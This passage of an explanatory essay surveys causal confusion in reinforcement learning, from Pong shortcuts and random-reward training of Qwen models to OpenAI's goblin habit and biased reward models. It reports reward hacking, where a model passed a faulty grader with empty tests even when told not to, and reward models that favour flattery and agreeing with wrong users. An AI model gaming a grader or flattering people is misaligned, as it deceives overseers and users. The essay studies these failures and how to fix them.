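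A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of the altered levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, which suggests that the standard agent got most of its coins in passing. The paper also tested ACE, a method that lets an agent keep learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin. However, someone still has to supply levels where the coin is not at the end.

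### The opponent's paddle

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents had learned to watch this paddle. The researchers discovered this by building agents whose decisions a person can read as a series of comparisons between objects on the screen. One agent chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

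Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of a player that moved at random and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The correlation therefore appears even without an agent's policy choosing the moves. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to follow.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Both the readable agents and standard ones fell to about the level of random play. After the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, so the game can be played without seeing the opponent.

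Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player, but did not show what the agents used the opponent's paddle for. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested, from experiments with a home-made version of Pong, that agents facing an opponent that always tracks the ball might use its paddle to infer where the ball is.

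Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with more agents and games. In their easier version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. DQN agents' average score fell from 19 to −15, and PPO agents' from 18 to −15. DQN's replay buffer had protected it in the mazes but couldn't here, because the opponent had followed the ball in every game stored in the buffer. Agents trained with a third method, IMPALA, dropped only from 9 to 6. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but didn't test them.

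They also compared agents with people on 15 games, each with one altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the altered games, while every type of agent did much worse in most of them. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of them. These drops don't all have the same cause. An agent that fails when its character changes colour may not recognise the character. In Pong, the evidence for a specific shortcut is stronger because Delfosse and colleagues could read the rule and remove the paddle from the inputs.

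### A cue that triggers a search

The newest example of a correlation supplied by designers comes from *Spurious Tool Use*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models that could search the web or run Python code. They used 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and rewarded correct final answers. In some training runs they added a cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a web-index reference. The cue gave no information about whether a search was necessary.

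They then added the same label to school maths problems. The models made 40.1 searches per 100 problems with the label, compared with 0.9 without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. A model can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so rewarding the final answer does little to discourage the habit. A test that checks only answers can also miss it.

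The shortcut appeared only for search, the tool the models had learned to use well. They improved at factual questions during training but made little progress on the maths problems, and code-like cues attached to the maths problems caused few needless uses of Python. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

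To fix this, they had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't. This almost eliminated the needless searches without reducing accuracy. The judge must be able to identify which questions can be answered without a search, but it doesn't have to detect that a label is misleading.

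## Language models rewarded at random

Skinner's pigeons got food regardless of what they did. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models in mathematics in a similar way, rewarding answers at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, they report that this raised one model's test score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The result is surprising because a model trained with this method should learn nothing from random rewards.

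### Why random rewards should cancel out

Shao and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models with outcome rewards. For each problem, the model produces a group of rollouts, 16 in this case. A program normally checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of rollout i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

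As in PPO, the advantage compares a result with an average, but here the average comes from all the model's attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

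Suppose a coin toss sets the rewards and the model writes Python code in 10 of its 16 answers. On average, five of those 10 are rewarded and five are penalised, so the pushes towards and away from writing Python cancel out. Likewise, if 12 answers are right, on average six of them are rewarded and six are penalised. In the toy model of Skinner's account, a habit took over when a lucky pairing strengthened it more than a missed one weakened it. Here, subtracting the group's average reward makes the two effects equal.

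Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a more general result. In theory, the speed of learning from an unreliable checker is proportional to

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

For a coin toss, J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A single run can still drift because the tosses don't balance perfectly, but the reward doesn't push it towards better answers.

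### What the coin toss did

Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with 49.4% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues trained it with five kinds of reward, and all of them helped.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

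The exact odds of a reward made little difference. The model eventually improved by 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a 0.1% chance of one. When there was no chance of a reward, the model didn't change, because every advantage was zero.

Most other models, including Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, gained little from random rewards or got worse. The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, random rewards added 10.2 points to the Qwen model's score. On the 2025 edition, whose questions appeared after the model's training data had been collected, every type of reward except true rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

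### A habit that was already there

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of its answers without Python. After training with random rewards, it used Python in as many as 95.6% of its answers.

If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28 = 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. So more frequent use of Python could explain roughly half the improvement.

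Shao and colleagues tested whether writing Python helps the model answer correctly or only accompanies correct answers, as it might if the model used Python on easier problems. They made the model start every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Without any training, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same statement reduced a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Writing Python therefore helps the Qwen model, while a Llama model has no comparable habit worth strengthening.

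Python explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the Qwen model stopped improving. But when they rewarded wrong answers under the same restriction, it improved on MATH-500 as much as before. They suggest that training can also strengthen other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. When Shao and colleagues replaced the model's usual instructions with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, it scored 68.8% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to claims of better reasoning that rest on low starting scores, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves alone. By that standard, random rewards achieved very little, raising the model's score only to about 71%.

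### Clipping as a hidden push

None of this explains why random rewards would favour Python. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a limit on how much each update can change the model. GRPO uses each batch of rollouts for several small updates. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model generated the rollouts, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. The reverse applies once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

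A token that started with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. If its probability happens to fall below 0.68, penalties stop lowering it but rewards still raise it, so any net push from clipping is upward. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping starts to push it back down after a rise of only 0.004. Over many updates, this could make common choices more common and keep rare ones rare, even though the rewards contain no information.

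Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the limit and, in separate runs, by making only one update per batch so that no token could reach it. Neither version produced a reliable gain, although some runs without the limit improved a lot by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Their models often improved without clipping, and some got worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping is too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

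Under random rewards, the ordinary updates point in random directions and mostly cancel, so the calculation is less decisive than it looks. A push one seventeenth as large but in a constant direction would match the ordinary updates' combined effect after about 17² = 289 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The runs that improved without clipping are harder to reconcile with Shao and colleagues' explanation. Their February 2026 revision, published two months after Chen and colleagues' paper, still attributes the improvement to clipping.

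Chen and colleagues found that clipping narrows the range of a model's outputs, which they measured by *entropy*. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over many answers. It fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy sometimes improved in both cases. Narrowing should help a model if its most likely answers are right and harm it if they are wrong. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its score fluctuated without much improvement.

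### Questions the model had seen before

The improvement could also come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

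The Qwen model's original training data evidently included many of the test questions, a problem known as *contamination*. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards only made the model better at retrieving the answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems, each a string of five or 10 operations on numbers, fractions and powers. True rewards steadily improved the model's results on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

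This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general. It is weaker evidence that the MATH-500 gains came from memory, because the new problems, besides being newer, consist entirely of long calculations. Writing Python code without running it may help less with those than with setting up a word problem.

Some of the model's behaviour also doesn't look like reciting stored answers. Shao and colleagues note that the model stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar problems, so it must have learned something about the method. But it stops using Python when they retell the same problem as a different story, which suggests that the habit depends on familiar wording. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the model's answers to incomplete problems. The two explanations may therefore overlap if the model's training data included worked solutions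 in Python.

### Gains in other models

Memory of MATH-500 would be a poor explanation for the gains from random rewards if models that had not seen the test also improved. Chen and colleagues report such gains in QwQ-32B and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Without clipping, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the updates grew out of control around step 150. With clipping, its gains were similar to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains.

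These results suggest that Qwen2.5-Math isn't the only model that can benefit, but they don't rule out memorization. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-Math. Chen and colleagues write that both the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the model it was distilled from show contamination on MATH-500, although their appendix describes the Llama family as uncontaminated.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. If c of a group's G answers are right, true rewards give a total push towards right answers of c(G − c)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. This is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Rewarding answers by coin toss reduces the average push to zero in both cases, a loss of 4 in the first and 1.75 in the second. The random swings are also smaller in the second case. This explains why strong models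 have steadier scores under random rewards, but not why those scores go up.

### Inside the trained model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of memory in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied activity from a trained version of the model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked how often this restored the trained version's correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers. Strengthening or weakening particular parts of these layers raised or lowered the model's scores on contaminated tests. They found no similar pattern in a Llama model.

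They also tracked the probabilities the model gave to text during training. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more likely, while the full text of problem and answer became less likely. In Llama, both became less likely. The first pattern would be expected if training had strengthened a direct route from familiar questions to stored answers while weakening the model's general ability to predict text.

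Yan and colleagues measured probabilities in a model rewarded for wrong answers, so those measurements may not apply to random rewards, which don't depend on what the model writes. They also assumed that the model had memorised the answer to every question it got wrong before training and right afterwards, but some of those improvements could have come from using Python more often. Their interventions show that particular parts of the network affect the scores, but not that recall is all those parts do.

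Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in October 2026 and found the question still open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Even the basic finding doesn't always replicate. Random rewards gave no consistent improvement in an experiment by Oertell and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues discuss, but that experiment used smaller updates and cut rollouts off at 1,024 tokens.

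The evidence seems strong for both a useful existing habit and contamination, and a model could have both. It is still unclear why random rewards bring them out so consistently in some experiments. Clipping is the most specific explanation proposed, but the two main tests of it gave conflicting results.

### How far the comparison with pigeons holds

Random rewards, like the pigeons' timed food, seem mostly to bring out habits that the learner already had. Birds of different species foraged in their own ways, and models from different families respond differently to the same random reward scheme. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a direct test of how much the learner matters, in which two versions of a model were trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

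Skinner's mechanism may still play a small part. Results varied widely across Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping, as one would expect if early luck strengthened different habits in different runs.

The models differ from the pigeons in several ways. Food triggers a pigeon's feeding behaviour, but a language model in this kind of training never observes its reward, which is a number in the calculation that updates it. The model's use of Python must therefore come from the maths problem and its earlier training. GRPO also penalises the losing answers as strongly as it rewards the winning ones, whereas nobody penalised the pigeons.

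The most important difference is that writing Python helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve problems, whereas pecking the wall does nothing to bring timed food. Writing Python doesn't affect whether the model gets the random reward, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the model acts as if it did. One of the OLMo models comes closer to superstition. Before any of this training, it wrote Python in 98% of its answers, but it got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without Python.

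The definition of superstition fits some of the researchers better than it fits the models. A team that trains a Qwen model with a new reward and sees the score rise may conclude that the reward taught the model something, when almost any reward would have raised the score. Replacing the reward with a coin toss intervenes on the supposed cause and exposes the mistake. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods on other models. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for the rest. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a conference in 2026 recommends that future studies include meaningless rewards as a control and test several families of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one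 from the Qwen family.

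## The goblins in ChatGPT: a judge that took a word for a quality

Unlike a random reward, one with a small, steady bias pushes a model in the same direction every time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT, whose models had developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first measured how often its model used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked staff to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when, according to Gizmodo,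 some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

A second investigation found that most of the goblins appeared when users had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

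The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but the word also seemed to become more common with each new model, so staff suspected the training. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. A reward unaffected by mentions of creatures would have done so in about half.

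OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when staff tracked the word during training, they found that its use had risen by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. To use invented figures, if the word went from 8% to 24% of answers with the prompt, it would have gone from 0.1% to about 0.3% without it.

The models' own outputs then helped spread the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

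OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

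### Whose mistake it was

The reward seems to have scored a correlate of playful writing as if it were playfulness. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are playful and the rest are dull, and creatures such as goblins appear in 50 of the playful answers and five of the dull ones. Then 91% of the answers with a creature are playful, so a judge that gives extra points for creatures will usually be right. But if the model puts a creature in every answer, half of them will still be dull. P(playful | creature) is 0.91 and P(playful | do(creature)) is 0.5, much as with the barometer and the storm.

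The staff who compared answers to the same task came close to testing this. Their comparison rules out that goblins merely turn up in answers to more whimsical questions, but the answers with goblins may still have been livelier throughout and scored higher for that reason. A cleaner test would add the word to an otherwise unchanged answer and score it again. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

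On a more charitable reading, the reward may have been accurate for each answer taken alone, since OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A judge that is given one answer at a time cannot measure how often the model has already made the same joke.

On either reading, using more creature words was a correct response to the reward while the Nerdy prompt was present, because they tended to bring higher scores. A pigeon that pecks a key that really does deliver grain isn't superstitious either. The model's error was to keep the habit where the reward didn't apply. This does resemble superstition, especially that of Neuringer's pigeons, which went on pecking after their food had become free.

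The resemblance to superstition is limited, because a model that never observes its rewards can't wrongly attribute a later reward to having mentioned a goblin. Training under the Nerdy prompt changed the same network that answers users without that prompt, and the habit of mentioning goblins could persist there as long as nothing penalised it. Once answers with goblins became training examples, using the word also accurately imitated those examples, so training now directly encouraged the habit outside the Nerdy setting.

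### How a reward model becomes confused

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward, but the same error is well documented in reward models trained on people's choices. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* calls it "reward confusion" (2024), meaning causal confusion that arises while a system is learning a reward. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares two outputs A and B and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices under the formula

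P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If B's score is one point higher, the model predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time. Any feature that is more common in the chosen outputs helps the scores fit people's choices, whether or not it influenced them. Reinforcement learning then searches for outputs with high scores, including outputs unlike any that people have compared.

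Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of the problem. They used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They added varying amounts of random movement to a skilled robot's behaviour to produce good and bad attempts, and used the true reward to decide which attempt in each pair was better. They then trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons and a new robot to maximise the model's scores.

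| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots had learned the behaviour that the reward models rewarded. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad robot's behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the bad robot scored 45.0 on average and the other robot scored 3.4.

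The feeding robot shows how this can happen even when the reward model uses a relevant feature. In the training attempts, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face. If positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative, "a smaller number is better" and "closer is better" give the same ranking while the spoon is in front. The reward model had learned something like the first rule, which ranks 10 centimetres behind the mouth above the mouth itself, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the reward model had learned a slight correlation between fast joints and good attempts, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

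Accuracy on new pairs was a poor predictor of these problems. When Tien and colleagues added various kinds of error to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot a great deal, but it didn't help the feeding robot, whose main problem was a relevant input used in the wrong way.

The number of comparisons also makes the training data look more varied than it was. 324 attempts can form exactly 52,326 pairs, so the reward models were probably trained on only a few hundred attempts, hardly any of them with a spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues suggest asking for new preferences as the robot learns, so that a person could see the spoon go the wrong way and prefer a different attempt.

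### Changing one feature at a time

With text, researchers can intervene directly by editing an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. Because the language model had produced both versions, its own style couldn't account for the difference in score.

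They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

Some of this bias was visible in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a small imbalance that seems to have become a much stronger preference in the reward models.

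Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on edited pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average, with most of the improvement in jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the correction went too far. The edited pairs may have contributed by showing the feature only in losing answers, which would train a model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it.

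*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes an attempt to teach reward models directly which features are irrelevant. Some of the training pairs differ in a feature that matters. Others contain two answers to a question that neither addresses, and are labelled "tie". A reward model that favours bullet points for their own sake will get a tied pair wrong when only one answer uses them.

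Some of the best reward models of 2026 also overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to school maths problems and made them longer without changing the result. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected training data to prevent this, penalised length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

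Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, on questions they could answer correctly by themselves.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by finding a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to each one and removing it. This barely affected the overall quality of the scores. The method didn't work for agreement, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

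All these tests need someone to choose a feature first. *SteerRM* (2026) compares the same content with and without formatting, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works from a list of five features, including exclamation marks. Nobody would have thought to include goblins. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases nobody has named in advance. It identified six, mostly features that make an answer seem more complete or professional, and used edited pairs to make three reward models more resistant to them. Such a search might have found the goblins if the answers it examined had contained enough of them.

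### How far a rewarded habit spreads

A better judge would have prevented the goblins, but the judge's flaw doesn't explain why they spread beyond the Nerdy setting. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small language models on answers that all mentioned goblins, each time under one system prompt, and then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

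How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and in 39% with others. After training under more distinctive personas, the averages were 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% with others. On that evidence, training under a Nerdy prompt alone should have produced a habit that rarely appeared under other prompts.

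The result changed if the model had first received some goblin training without a system prompt. That training alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and further training under a persona raised the figure to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. The habit tended to spread more widely the closer a prompt's effect on the network was to that default before training, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

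In OpenAI's case, the reused answers may have had the same effect as the earlier training. If some of them taught the model to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt, later rewards under that prompt would have had a wider effect. This is a guess, since Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation and used far smaller models.

Another experiment did use rewards, on programming problems with a faulty grader. A solution earned full marks if the model's own test ran without an error, so an empty test was enough. After training, the model cheated in this way in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. This differs somewhat from the goblin problem because the questions still described the test that made cheating possible, so the model was in a situation like the one where it had earned rewards.

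Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the cheating by penalizing the model during training whenever its answers without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested, and most of the improvement in accuracy remained. In the goblin experiment, a similar penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The penalty can be used without knowing which habit to look for, but it can't remove a habit that the original model already had.

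A habit may also spread unevenly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on stories about characters with distinctive behaviours, those behaviours transferred most strongly to new personas that resembled the characters. OpenAI suggests something similar, half in jest, when it explains the goblins in its coding agent by saying that Codex is "quite nerdy".

### Habits that nobody would notice

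"Goblin" is easy to notice because it is rare, funny and simple to count. But the first count included it only because one researcher happened to see it, and the cause was discovered about four months later. OpenAI hasn't said how common the word was originally. If it appeared in one answer in 10,000, a rise of 175% would take it to 2.75 in 10,000, and someone who read 1,000 answers before the rise and 1,000 after it would probably never see the word.

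A missing phrase is harder to notice than an extra one. A model trained against the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested might gradually stop admitting uncertainty, and each confident answer would look normal, though they didn't train any models to check this. They found that all five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4, and no reader could detect such a preference from a single score.

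Some habits may leave no trace in the text. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge with a trait scored lists unrelated in meaning to that trait, and the model trained on those scores acquired it. Counting words in the lists would not have revealed the trait. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. But that test requires a second judge without the trait, and a developer who doesn't suspect the trait has no reason to look for one.

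## Language models that learn about causes from text

Before a language model receives any rewards, it learns to predict text, one token at a time. This stage, called *pre-training*, resembles behavioural cloning in driving and robotics, because the model never acts and has only a record of what people did. Most of what it learns about causes comes from this record.

Kirk and Krueger (2022) argued in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* that a language model that learns about causes from text may get them systematically wrong. The scaling hypothesis is that training ever larger networks on ever more recorded data can produce generally competent AI, or at least a strong foundation for it.

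### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

Kirk and Krueger give the example of someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the weather is sunny. A model given data on clothes and purchases, but not on the weather, might infer that shorts make people buy ice cream. They suppose that a person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time otherwise.

Suppose also that people wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 20% of other days, and that only the weather affects whether they buy ice cream. One town has sun on 800 days out of 1,000, and another on 200. In the sunny town, people wear shorts on 520 days (480 sunny, 40 not) and buy ice cream on 442 of them. In the cloudy town, they wear shorts on 280 days (120 sunny, 160 not) and buy ice cream on 148 of them.

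| Chance of ice cream | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| On days with shorts | 85% | 53% | 74% |
| On days without shorts | 68% | 32% | 47% |
| If a coin toss decides who wears shorts | 77% | 38% | 58% |

Kirk and Krueger criticise *empirical risk minimisation*, which is training a model to make its average error on the recorded data as small as possible. If the model can't tell the towns apart, its best prediction for a day with shorts is 74%, which is 11 points too low in the sunny town and 21 points too high in the cloudy one. Ten times as many days from the same two towns would leave the prediction at 74%. Adding days only from the cloudy town would improve the forecasts there but make them worse in the sunny one.

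They conclude that varied data are not enough. Either the mix of climates in the data has to match the mix where people will use the model, or the data have to include the missing factor or a label that stands in for it.

Such a label can correct the forecasts without correcting the belief about causes. A model that knew the name of the town would correctly predict 85% in one and 53% in the other. But within each town it would still find that ice cream is more common on days with shorts, even though handing out shorts at random would not increase ice cream sales. A record of the weather would correct both the forecasts and the belief about causes.

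The formula in the post averages 90% and 25%, weighted by how often the sun shines. This gives the bottom row of the table, the result of an intervention, whereas the top row depends on how often the sun shines on days when people wear shorts. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both rows differ between the towns.

Once a model trained on recordings starts to act, its actions create situations that the recordings don't cover, as when the driving program never began to brake. Kirk and Krueger thought this more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than to stop them from becoming highly competent.

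### What observation leaves open

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, is about what we can infer about Y from seeing X. The second, intervention, is about what happens to Y if someone sets X. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened to Y in a particular case if X had been different.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. A causal model is a full set of rules for how each variable gets its value. For almost every causal model, there is another that gives the same probability to everything an observer could see but a different answer to some question about interventions. Exceptions exist, but someone who picked a model at random from the whole continuous range would have zero probability of picking one.

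The barometer was a small example, since the true and false accounts both fitted the same record of storms. Knowing the causal diagram would settle which account is right, but the theorem implies that this knowledge generally has to come from outside the observations.

What counts as an observation is less obvious when the data are text, because text can include the results of interventions that the model reading it did not make. A list of clothes and purchases contains only associations, but a record that a shopkeeper gave out shorts at random and sold no more ice cream than before gives the result of an intervention.

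### Replies to the argument

One commenter on the post pointed out that text contains general lessons about causes, such as the warning that correlation is not causation, and specific facts, such as that the moon causes tides. This challenges the premise that recorded data contain only correlations. Kirk and Krueger's side accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that doing so would take some causal reasoning. They doubted that models would learn to do it "robustly", and doubted even more that models would apply what they had read in their own internal reasoning. When the commenter cited GPT-3's success on maths word problems, they replied that doing well on a certain range of problems differs from being able to do maths reliably.

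The same commenter observed that people also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own controlled trials, so a learner may not need to act to get causes right. Another participant objected that babies experiment constantly, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The commenter replied that such play mainly teaches basic physics and helps less with uncertain relationships among three or more variables, which people often get wrong unless they have studied the subject. Skinner's card players presumably experimented this way as babies, but they still adopted rituals for changing their luck.

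*OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* (OOD means "out of distribution"), a comment on the post, objects instead that a neural network could infer a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors that he could not observe. The reply was that a model trained only on recordings could guess at such a factor but could not check the guess, and that Mendel had needed to intervene to make his discovery.

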